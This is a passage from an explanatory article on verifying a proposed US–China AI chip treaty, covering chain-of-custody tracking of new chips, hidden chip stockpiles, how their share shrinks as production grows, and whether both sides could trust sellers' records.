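A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Under the MIRI draft, a council that initially consists of the United States and China approves short-notice visits to suspect sites, and the council's decisions generally require consensus. Read literally, these provisions would let either country block an inspection of its own site.

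### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. The MIRI draft would place monitors at logic and HBM factories, then follow each chip through packaging, testing and assembly until an operator installs it in a registered cluster. Companies would record every transfer, a practice known as chain of custody.

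The records would form a balance at each step. Suppose a factory completes 1,000 wafers of H100 dies:

1. At 60 dies per wafer, the wafers contain 60,000 dies. If 40,000 pass their tests, the factory should have 20,000 rejects to show inspectors.
2. The packaging plant receives the 40,000 good dies and 200,000 HBM stacks. If 38,800 packages work, it should have 1,200 failed ones.
3. Each working package gets an identity that inspectors can check. If operators later register 38,300 of them, the other 500 disappeared somewhere between packaging and installation.

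Inspectors would know which companies to question because each transfer has a sender and a recipient. Baker would add instruments on the chipmaking machines, checks on the factory's purchases of materials, and monitoring at its gates. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for gate monitoring. For up to 13 years, it let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving former missile plants and sometimes X-ray them. But a tray of finished dies, unlike a missile, fits in a briefcase, so counts inside a chip factory would matter more than checks at the gate.

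The records would also need a starting inventory of loose dies, memory stacks and half-finished chips, because a state could enter the agreement with a die bank like Huawei's. Two million hidden dies and eight million memory stacks would be enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, and monitors at the wafer factories would not detect their assembly.

Scher and colleagues suggest that states could ban all production of new AI chips if monitoring failed. The treaty notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* include the same fallback. A ban would remove the need to track new chips, but it would make any hidden old ones more important.

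### How long a hidden stock matters

Suppose a state has 5 million H100e on the day an agreement starts and hides a million of them. The table shows the hidden share of its total stock if production stops and if it continues at either of two rates. It leaves out losses, which would affect hidden and declared chips about equally.

| Years after the start | Total doubles every 9 months | Total doubles every 2 years | Production stops |
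|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 20% |

At the faster rate, the hidden chips would fall below a tenth of the total within a year, so a poor baseline would soon have little effect on the balance between countries. If production stopped, the hidden share would stay at 20%, and any cuts to the declared stock would raise it.

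Scher and colleagues object to any use of shares because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the hidden million ran as one cluster, it could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 17 minutes. After ten years of losses at 5% a year, the remaining 600,000 H100e would need 28 minutes. Improving algorithms could also let the same chips train better models over time. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year, and the draft would therefore also restrict research on algorithms.

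The obsolescence of older chips helps an agreement meant to preserve a balance of computing power, as long as production continues, but it helps very little with one that bans training above a fixed size.

### Can the two sides trust the same records?

Scher and colleagues think that states could verifiably consolidate most AI chips. They expect the work to go quickly at first because a few sites hold the great majority of chips. They also note that even secret government programmes have probably bought chips through traceable channels. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. But they have low confidence in most of their ratings, which assume political will like that behind the American response to the 11 September attacks.

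The sellers' records would be far more useful for the American baseline than for China's. In the estimate for the end of 2025, before subtracting losses, legal imports make up only 23% of China's stock. Another 33% was smuggled, and the sellers of those chips know the first buyer but not the final one. The other 45% or so is Chinese-made, so checking a declaration of those chips against sales records would mean comparing one Chinese source with another.

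China, for its part, might suspect that Washington had ordered Nvidia, an American company, to leave secret deliveries out of its records. TSMC's packaging counts and the South Korean memory makers' shipments could test that suspicion, because those companies are outside the United States. Using TSMC's records would require Taiwan's cooperation, which is awkward in a treaty that China helps to lead. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

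The drafters expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. They admit that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a state undermines its own search, so they recommend that governments start tracking chips before any agreement exists. The American export rule of November 2026 would provide some of this tracking for legal shipments to five countries.

Recording chips early is more valuable when the stock is growing fast. If the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every nine months and an agreement took effect in three years, about 94% of the chips in the baseline would be made between now and then. Governments that began recording serial numbers at the factory now would have most of the baseline on file by then, though they would need China's cooperation to record Huawei's chips.
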